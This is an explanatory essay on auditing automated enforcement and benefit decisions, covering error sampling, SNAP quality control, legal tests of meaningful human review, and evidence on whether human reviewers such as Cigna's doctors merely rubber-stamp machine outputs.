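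Traffic cameras in Queensland, Australia, show the scale of the problem. They photograph drivers to detect phone use and unfastened seatbelts, and an AI system examines the photographs first. The state's transport department has used the cameras, which Acusensus developed, since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

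| Stage | Number in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments that the vendor's staff checked | 2.7 million |
| Possible offences that the state revenue office reviewed | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

The AI flagged about 24 assessments for each fine that followed. Its job at this stage is to sift possible offences for people to review, and they reject most of what it flags. That ratio would be terrible if the AI were judging guilt. Two people at the revenue office review every possible offence before the office issues a fine. Checking how carefully such reviewers look requires separate tests.

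The other 205.7 million assessments never reached this chain of human review. If 0.1% of them contained a real offence, the system missed about 206,000 offences, well over the number of fines. Finding no offences in a random sample of 3,000 would not rule that out. It would be more efficient to sample many photographs that the AI scored just below its cut-off and fewer from the rest, then weight the results.

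The transport department audits the AI every week to check that its results match human assessments. The published report doesn't give the results of those checks or an error rate, or specify whether the checks cover photographs that the AI dismissed. The audit office examined policies, risks and controls, but did not reassess a sample of photographs itself. Its main criticism was that the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for the past year. The criticism is fair, but drivers would still not have learned from a completed assessment how often the cameras are wrong.

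### Deciding each case again

An auditor re-deciding a case should start without knowing the machine's answer and use evidence the machine did not produce. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, has been doing something close to this on a large scale. Caseworkers still take part in SNAP decisions, but the method would also suit fully automated ones.

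Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require each state to draw two samples, one of households receiving SNAP benefits and one of households that it refused, suspended or cut off. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors re-examine each file in the first sample, interview the household again and gather new information about its circumstances. Federal reviewers then re-check part of that sample to produce the official error rate.

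The Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) covers 45,909 state reviews of households receiving benefits, 17,311 of which federal staff re-checked. The official error rate was 11.68% of the money paid out, mostly overpayments and excluding errors below $54. About 16% of households received the wrong amount. By 2025 the official rate had fallen to 10.62%, which the US agriculture department (USDA, 2026) puts at $10.1 billion.

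Among households that states had refused, suspended or cut off, the error rate was 44.52%. That figure includes cases in which the state broke a procedural rule, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of these households should have been getting benefits. The method for checking these cases is also weaker. According to the eCFR, the reviewer mainly verifies the reason for a refusal from documents in the agency's own file, and may contact the household only in certain instances. If a clerk lost a payslip that would have proved the household eligible, the file may well support the refusal.

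Wrongful sanctions do the most harm to the person affected, so an enforcement agency should have its best evidence about them. An auditor checking a sample of fines could ask the drivers for their accounts, and might learn something missing from the agency's records, such as that a car had been sold or a sign was hidden.

### When the estimate carries consequences

SNAP's national error rate is quite precise, with a 95% range of about 11.2% to 12.2%. State rates are less precise because their samples are much smaller. Nevada's official rate for 2023 was 6.71%, with a range of about 4.6% to 8.8%.

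Under a federal law passed in 2025, states with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of their benefits, in most cases as soon as October 2027. At Nevada's 2023 spending, the lowest charge would have been about $47 million a year, and the sample was too imprecise to show whether the state's error rate was above or below 6%. An older SNAP penalty handles this better because it applies only when there is a 95% statistical probability, two years running, that the state's rate is more than 105% of the national one. Anyone who makes money or a shutdown depend on an audit result should allow for sampling error in a similar way.

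Cases that the auditor could not finish also add uncertainty. In 2023, SNAP reviewers completed about 84% of the cases they should have reviewed. Suppose an auditor selects 1,000 cases, completes 840 and finds errors in 84. The error rate among completed cases is 10%. If all 160 unfinished cases were correct, the true rate in the sample would be 8.4%, and if all of them were wrong, it would be 24.4%. The true rate is probably nearer the low end, but the cases of people who have moved or don't answer letters may well contain more errors than average.

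### From errors to causes

SNAP reviewers record which part of a case was wrong and why, because an agency can't tell what to fix from an error rate alone. In 2023, states caused about 57% of the errors by value and households about 42%, but the states' share of underpayments was 82%. An agency that looked only at the total might concentrate on dishonest or forgetful claimants and overlook its own mistakes that leave people underpaid.

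An auditor of an automated system can usually trace each error to one of four causes: a false input, a misreading of the law, a badly chosen setting, or a fact that was unavailable to the system. The auditor can then search the log for every other case with the same cause. Even one error in a sample deserves a full investigation, because the agency will need a list of all the affected cases to correct them.

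The audit report should state the legal standard the auditor applied, how the auditor drew the sample, how many cases remained unfinished, the error rate with its range, separate results for sanctions and cleared cases, and the causes of the errors found. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a claim of 99% accuracy rests on 100 cases or 100,000, or whether the auditor compared the decisions with the law or only with the agency's own manual.

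### Who does the auditing

Agencies have an interest in finding few errors. The SNAP figures suggest how much this can matter, because states report their own error rates before federal reviewers check them. In 2023 the official rate was higher than the state's own in 45 of the 52 jurisdictions with a measured official rate. Some of the gap may be unintentional, since a hurried reviewer is more likely to miss a real error than to record a false one.

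The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* discusses past quality-control misconduct by certain states under the heading of agency fraud. After a series of integrity reviews, the federal government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The Food and Nutrition Service uses the term "mitigation" for one form of cheating, in which states try to shrink an error instead of reporting it accurately. The new charges will give states a stronger reason to do this.

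Federal re-checking of part of a state's sample is a good defence because it exposes state reviewers who are too lenient. Nevada's own reviews, for instance, put its error rate at 5.40%, comfortably below 6%. A state that fails to produce evidence can also be assigned a higher error rate. Delaware completed only 42% of its reviews and broke the sampling rules, so the federal government assigned it a rate of 22.80%, well above the 13.88% the state had reported.

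An enforcement agency could copy this arrangement. Its own audit staff would check cases every month, and an outside body would decide some of them again. The audit staff should not include anyone who wrote the rule or set its thresholds. Queensland's Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, similarly told a committee that her office was the final check and that it would be better for checks to start within the agencies, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

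Outside auditors also need access, so they must first know that a system exists. Queensland had no complete register of the AI in use across its public sector, and the transport department had no full list of its own. An auditor needs to be able to demand such a list, see the original evidence, run test cases through the system and publish the results. The auditor also needs to draw cases directly from the complete log, because the sampling arithmetic doesn't apply if the agency picks the files.

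### Impact assessments and vendors' own reports

Some documents that agencies publish about their systems look like audits, but nobody re-decided any cases to produce them. Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by risk, which affects how staff then handle them. Before using such a system, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that covers matters such as whether the system affects people's rights, uses sensitive data and leaves a person in control. The answers produce a weighted score and an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards required. The immigration department published its assessment of the visa system along with a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body.

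*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found that applicants could not see how the department reached decisions and tried to work it out from one another's experiences. The documents described a uniform procedure, but applicants' circumstances differed with their nationality and position in the world. The paper also found that waiting was itself a serious burden, which the assessment did not adequately capture.

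People who post on Reddit are probably not typical applicants, and they may blame the triage system for delays it did not cause. Still, the point about waiting is useful to an auditor, because a triage system can do harm without refusing anybody. An audit should compare how long similar applicants waited and check whether those in the slow queue belonged there. The questionnaire is worth completing because it makes officials think about safeguards before launch. But it records only what the department expects to happen, and checking those expectations requires a sample of real applications.

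Reports by vendors are weaker still. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for companies that sell AI to US state and local governments. Of 39 completed forms, 21 contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure of performance without giving numbers. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used public test data, so buyers could not repeat them or use them to compare products. One vendor, for example, reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing".

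The researchers also interviewed vendors and officials. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes completed copies in a searchable registry, and vendors often treated filling it in as a chance to attract customers. Some answered questions about performance with figures for time saved. Many of these products handle permits or public enquiries, so sellers of enforcement systems might disclose more, but they have the same reasons to leave out bad results.

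Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are more useful for starting a conversation than as evidence. An agency can use a vague answer to decide what to ask next. The contract should then guarantee the auditor test runs, access to logs and notice of every new version, because the agency will have much less bargaining power after signing. In Queensland, the vendor owns and manages the AI, and the vendor's staff also do the first human check, so the department's weekly audits are especially important as a source of evidence that doesn't come from the vendor.

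### Using AI to check every decision

Auditors take samples because people can't re-decide millions of cases. An AI auditor might be able to, and it would then have a much better chance of finding errors concentrated in a small group. The main objection is that the auditing system may make the same mistakes as the system it audits.

Chohlas-Wood simulated a version of this idea for SNAP in November 2026. In the simulation, a language model reads each file before the first payment and flags possible errors for an experienced reviewer. The alternative is a statistical model that ranks cases by risk, and the reviewer searches the riskiest ones. In a combined method, the reviewer uses the risk ranking to decide which flags to check first, then searches cases without flags.

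The simulation covered the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, and 27 of these 49 jurisdictions started at or above the 6% threshold. The combined method brought 26 of the 27 below it, the risk ranking alone 25, and the AI flags alone 19. Where both the risk ranking and the combined method brought a jurisdiction below the threshold, the risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much.

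These results depend on assumptions about the AI, because nobody has yet measured how well it does this job. Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that a reviewer would spend 5 minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors. That is about 8 minutes per corrected error. In the simulation, an ordinary check of one part of a file takes 10 minutes and, if that part contains an error, corrects it half the time. If one part in ten contained an error, each correction would take an average of 200 minutes. Much of the time saved therefore follows from the assumptions, although the combined method still took less time in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied them one at a time.

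The simulation is more informative about the errors an AI auditor can't detect. If a claimant never mentioned a second job, the file will usually contain no trace of it, so the model has nothing to flag. In the simulation, AI flags alone quickly brought California's error rate below 6% but could not do so in Massachusetts. This may be because, according to official figures for 2023, the state agency caused 71% of the errors by value in California, while households caused 78% in Massachusetts.

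Suppose an enforcement system makes a million decisions and gets 10,000 wrong, half of them because of false data in the record. An AI auditor reads the same records, so it misses those 5,000 errors. It catches 80% of the other 5,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the correct decisions. People then have to check 13,900 cases, of which 4,000 are errors and 9,900 are false alarms, and 6,000 errors remain. An agency that expected the auditor to catch 80% of all errors would think only 2,000 were left.

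Two systems can also misread the law in the same way, particularly if the same company built them or they learned from similar material. GPT-5's paired tax programs, for instance, sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Using a model from another supplier may help, but giving the auditor different evidence, such as a separate log of the English speed signs, would probably help more.

An AI auditor is useful for finding errors but cannot reliably show that few exist. The agency still needs people to decide a random sample of cases again using independent evidence, including cases that both the enforcement system and the AI auditor passed. The agency can also use that sample to estimate how many errors the AI auditor misses.

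In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes giving audits legal weight in the United States. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a sufficiently important change to the model would require a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. Caputo expects this to reduce the burden on everyone, because one evaluation can support many decisions.

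The proposal would give agencies a strong reason to audit, which most of them now lack. But judges would have to be able to recognise a bad audit, such as one that found no errors in a sample of 300 or one that checked only the agency's own files. Judges should also defer only on the system's general reliability, so that a driver can still get somebody to look at her own evidence.

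## When a human signature counts as a decision

In many agencies the machine prepares a fine or a refusal and an official signs it. The signature can change which law applies. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions, in force since 5 February 2026, do not cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it.

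An agency therefore has a reason to spend as little as it can on human review. If it issues 100,000 refusals a year and an official spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs. At ten seconds each, it takes about 280 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. If either review were enough to exempt the refusals from the rules on automated decisions, the agency would save nearly ten salaries by choosing the shorter one. The people refused would then be worse off than with no reviewer, because they would lose the extra safeguards and gain only a ten-second review.

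In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner called this "quasi-automation", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The article's main example is Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse workers without input from supervisors. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said supervisors could override the system. The company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year, but that number doesn't show how often a supervisor looked at a case, or on what basis.

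### Authority, competence and influence

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities interpreted that word in guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorsed in 2018 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under the guidelines, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone routinely apply the machine's results without any real influence on them.

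A person can have authority or competence without the other. A clerk who needs a manager's permission for every change may understand the case but lacks authority. A manager who has never learned what a risk score means has authority but probably not competence. Someone with both may still have no influence in practice if 500 cases arrive each morning.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with a different way around Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

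The court was worried about a gap in protection. The lender could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and Article 22 would not have required SCHUFA to explain it if the score had not counted as a decision. The same gap could arise between two public bodies, for example if one agency scored benefit claimants for fraud and another stopped their payments. After the judgment, an official's signature at the second agency might not stop the first agency's score from counting as a decision. The judgment applies less obviously when one agency both calculates the score and acts on it, since that agency has to answer for the score anyway. The court also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and an official may follow a score nearly every time because it is nearly always right.

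Anyone applying the UK statute's test of meaningful human involvement must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. This gives an agency little direction. Under older AI guidance from the regulator, the ICO, reviewers should weigh the machine's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, described its new guidance on AI and automated decisions as still "forthcoming". The regulator is also preparing a statutory code and was collecting evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

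### Uber's missing reviewers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers they linked to suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were locked out. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions.

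Uber has appealed. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. But the case gives little guidance on how good such a review has to be, because the finding rested on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). An agency with a hurried reviewer could argue that its situation is different.

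In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed their cases. The court concluded that this human involvement was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. So an agency that relies on human reviewers needs to keep evidence of their qualifications and knowledge, as well as their signatures.

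An agency can also gain by arguing that nobody made a decision. The Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt without further interest. He relied on the letter and paid, but the office later demanded the interest. In 2018 a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court sided with the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. *Struggling to combat the code* (Sinclair, 2025) lists, among the questions that automation raises, whether an administrative decision requires human thought. The Pintarich majority held that it does. If an agency may disown a letter that favours a citizen because no official considered it, the agency should not be able to enforce a penalty that was issued the same way.

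### What the AI Act asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the system and its operators before any case arises. Developers of high-risk AI must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

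These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many enforcement systems will never come under Article 14, because the act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. It would not cover the Dutch table of speeding fines or Finland's €1,000 surcharge. Where Article 14 applies, it mostly requires that overseers be able to intervene. Its strictest provision applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must normally verify a match separately before anybody acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this disproportionate.

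### California accepts the machine's own data

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, covers employers that use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. State and local government bodies count as employers, so the law applies to an enforcement agency when it manages its own workers, but not when it fines the public. It is still worth studying because it defines what the human has to do. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

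An employer may not rely "solely" on the system. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the decision.

The weakness is that the reviewer may corroborate the machine's output using only the data that went into it, instead of personnel files, witness interviews or similar evidence. A supervisor could confirm that a warehouse worker was idle for 40 minutes by reading the same scanner log the system used, and never learn that the scanner was broken. An earlier version of the bill would have required "an independent investigation", according to an analysis on the California Legislature's website. Legislators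 also dropped a provision letting workers sue, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The civil penalty is only $500 per violation.

Once the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has shown that an employer used a system for a disciplinary decision, the law requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules. This strengthens the provision, because the law doesn't define "primarily" and employers will be tempted to claim that the system was only one factor among several. Enforcement agencies could accept the same burden of proof when somebody challenges a signature.

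The legal tests differ most on a reviewer who is neither careless nor very thorough, such as an official who understands the system, has the power to cancel a penalty and spends 20 seconds comparing the result with the data the system used.

| Rule | Is this review enough? |
| --- | --- |
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Probably not, if other relevant information was available |
| UK statute | Unclear until the new guidance or regulations arrive |
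| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, since it sets no minimum for examining a case |
| California's SB 947 | Probably, if the data supports the result |

The police checks that missed the timing fault in England's variable speed cameras would probably have satisfied the Californian standard.

### Must the official know how reliable the system is?

Samiul Huq finds another test in ordinary English public law, and it applies whether or not a decision counts as automated. It comes from a dispute in Tameside, near Manchester, where a newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered the council to abolish them as previously planned. He doubted that it could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could do so without their help. The House of Lords ruled against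 him, and Lord Diplock explained that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it has to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output.

The imaginary camera described earlier was right about 91% of the drivers it flagged on one road and 49% on another. An official who sees only the word "flagged" doesn't know whether to expect one innocent driver in eleven or one in two, so can't judge how closely to check each case.

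It is unclear how far a court would enforce the duty. Huq acknowledges that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to ask. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The missing information has to be so important that deciding without it was irrational. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible.

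Suppose three agencies rely heavily on the same fraud score. The first has never asked about the score's error rate. The second has only a vendor's brochure reporting 90% accuracy in internal tests. The third has had independent staff check 300 past cases. A court might well find against the first. It could excuse the second, although the brochure is very little evidence of how the score performs on that agency's own cases. The duty would therefore prohibit complete indifference but wouldn't require a good audit.

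Paul Craig, a leading writer on administrative law, doubts that the existing standard is strict enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on that system being reliable. He can also cite a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. His reply is plausible, but none of these three cases involved AI, and judges may prefer to leave technical questions to the agency. Sinclair treats how much courts should defer to an AI model's predictions as an open question. In a lecture on AI in administration, Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, discussed ways in which judicial review is not yet suited to overseeing its use.

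The duty also falls on the authority as a whole. One study at headquarters could probably satisfy it for thousands of decisions, even if the officials who sign them never read the study. An agency that takes Huq's argument seriously should put the error rate on the reviewer's screen, preferably the rate for that type of case.

Claimants may have a stronger case when they can rely on a statute. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its statutory equality duty because it never tried to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Officers checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software itself.

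Britain's asylum system could be the next test. The Home Office has tried out AI tools that summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents for the officials who decide claims. A human makes every decision, so the safeguards for automated decisions may not apply. In the department's own evaluation, about 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. An official who reads only the summary cannot spot what it left out. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that there was no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions.

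### What people do with a machine's advice

All these tests rely on the assumption that a capable person with enough authority will notice when the machine is wrong. Researchers have studied this fairly extensively, and the results are mostly discouraging, though more mixed than critics of human review sometimes suggest.

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives several reasons why people rubber-stamp a computer's advice. They may lack the time, context or skills to decide the case themselves. Computers also seem rational, and following their advice makes an official feel less responsible. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which SmarterArticles cites, found that people become complacent about automation when they handle several tasks at once, as people in most offices do.

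In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Only some saw a computer's risk score. Those who did were still less accurate than the score alone, and they were poor at judging how accurate they or the computer had been. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

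In a second experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen had 2,140 people decide whether to release defendants or award government home-improvement loans. Seeing a risk score improved people's predictions but also changed how much weight they gave to risk. They became more cautious with loans, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the release decisions, the change in weighting increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over to officials. The mechanism is still a concern, because an official who sees "fraud risk: 80%" at the top of a file may think harder about fraud and less about whether the claimant can pay the rent.

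Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant and trained, experienced judges often overrode it. According to results quoted in Vital City's *What We're Reading*, the overrides raised misconduct before trial by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than chance.

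When these judges overrode the algorithm, they had authority, legal training and real influence on the result, so they would easily pass a test of meaningful involvement. Most of them still made the predictions worse. Legal tests of involvement establish whether a person took part, not whether that helped.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges relied much more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events, such as recently hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

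*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrasting result from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies used different tools and measures in different places, so neither shows that judges or algorithms are better in general, and an agency has to compare its own reviewers with its own system.

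Some evidence also suggests that people do not simply defer to computers. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily if it matched an ethnic stereotype, whatever its source. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over childcare benefits had just made them alert to discrimination.

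In the most encouraging study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-protection hotline where a technical fault caused a risk tool to show some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's records, so they had information that did not depend on the score.

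*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

Bail judges predict the future, but most enforcement concerns past events, which a reviewer can check by, for example, calling a car's owner or looking up what a road sign displayed. That is a reason to expect more from reviewers in enforcement, if they have such evidence and time to use it. A reviewer who has only the machine's own data is more like the participants in the first Green and Chen experiment.

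### Does requiring a human make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. It argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make governments feel entitled to use flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend a biased risk score on its own can defend it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the official doesn't catch the errors, the promise has made the public less safe and left the official easy to blame.

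Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works, before adopting a system. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

The one in ten judges who succeeded are a counterexample to the claim that people can't do the job. The hotline staff are a better one, because they responded to a real fault without having been selected for talent. But both cases support Green's demand for evidence. An agency that appoints ten reviewers doesn't know beforehand which of them, if any, will improve on the machine. If it gives all ten the same power to override, the bad overrides may far outnumber the good ones.

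AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who argues that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost, or to cope with legal constraints and too much work. This is true of some cases, such as routine extensions of time to pay a fine, which don't need an official's careful thought. That supports automating those cases openly, with the safeguards that the law attaches to automation, but it can't justify a signature whose main effect is to remove those safeguards.

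Green's alternative also has a weak point, because somebody has to judge the agency's evidence. Finland's deployment decisions come fairly close to the formal justification he wants, but Traficom could still publish a decision without test results after its system had been running for seven years. A rule that required evidence but let the agency decide whether it was good enough could legitimise a bad system, just as a nominal reviewer does.

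His argument is strongest against relying on a reviewer to make up for a system the agency could not otherwise defend, and weaker against adding a reviewer to a sound system, particularly if the reviewer hears from the person affected. An agency can tell which situation it is in by asking whether it would still use the system if the reviewer approved everything. If not, it is depending on the reviewer to catch errors, and before sending out the first penalty it should measure how many the reviewer catches.

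## Testing whether reviewers are rubber-stamping

An auditor has six main ways to find out whether reviewers catch the machine's errors. In rough order of cost, the auditor can:

1. compare the time reviewers spend on each case with the time it takes to read the file
2. check which evidence they opened
3. look for repeated wording in their reasons
4. compare the override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change, with the machine's error rate
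5. put seeded cases, which have a known correct answer, into reviewers' queues unannounced
6. have a second reviewer decide cases again without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's answer.

Timings, access logs and written reasons are easy to examine if the agency already stores them. They can reveal that a review never happened, but they can't show that a review works, since a person can spend ten minutes on a file and still approve a mistake. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. In enforcement that mostly means stopping wrongful sanctions, so the auditor eventually has to measure how many of these the reviewers stop.

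### Time per case

The auditor first needs to know how long a proper review takes. One way to find out is to time a few competent officials as they decide 30 ordinary files at their own pace. The auditor can then count how many real reviews were quicker than the fastest of these. Averages are less useful, because one long review can offset dozens of ten-second approvals.

A formula from search theory gives a rough idea of what haste costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses it to model people who check AI-written work. If κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

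1 − e^(−V/κ)

Suppose κ, the average time a reviewer needs to find an error, is 5 minutes. On an exponential curve, a reviewer who looks for 8 minutes has about an 80% chance of finding the error, and one who looks for 20 seconds has about a 6% chance. Real reviewers may not follow this curve, particularly if some errors are obvious from the first page. But an auditor can estimate κ by planting errors in old files and timing how long officials take to find them.

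The best-known failure on this test comes from Cigna, a US health insurer. Its doctors have a job similar to that of reviewers at an enforcement agency, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the code for a treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that the company doesn't cover. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials.

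One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Two months contain roughly 330 working hours, so a doctor who did nothing else would have had about ten seconds for each claim. An auditor can make this calculation from just the number of decisions and the staff rota, even if the system doesn't record time per case.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2023) later described PxDx as simple software for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the process automatically paid the vast majority of claims, that denials made up less than 1% of all the company's claims, and that patients had already had their treatment and mostly faced no extra cost. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm".

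These replies are relevant to how much harm the denials did, but they don't explain what a doctor could examine in 1.2 seconds. A simple matching rule may well be right most of the time. If so, the doctor's signature adds nothing to the rule's accuracy.

In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge rejected the argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He ruled only on whether the claims were plausible. In August 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and the trial was set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

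Measuring time can also make reviews worse if managers use the figures to reward speed. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, said the company logged doctors' review times on a dashboard and counted speed towards raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. An agency that records review times for an audit should not use them to set pay. It should also avoid announcing a minimum time, because reviewers can meet it by leaving a file open while they do something else.

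### Evidence, wording and signatures

Many case-handling systems can record which documents a user opens. The most important documents to check are those the machine did not use, such as a driver's letter or a separate log of what a road sign displayed. If 1,000 files contain a letter and reviewers opened only 120 of the letters, they can't have considered the other 880. The auditor can also check whether reviewers override the machine more often after opening a letter. If they don't, either the letters contain little of use or the reviewers are ignoring them.

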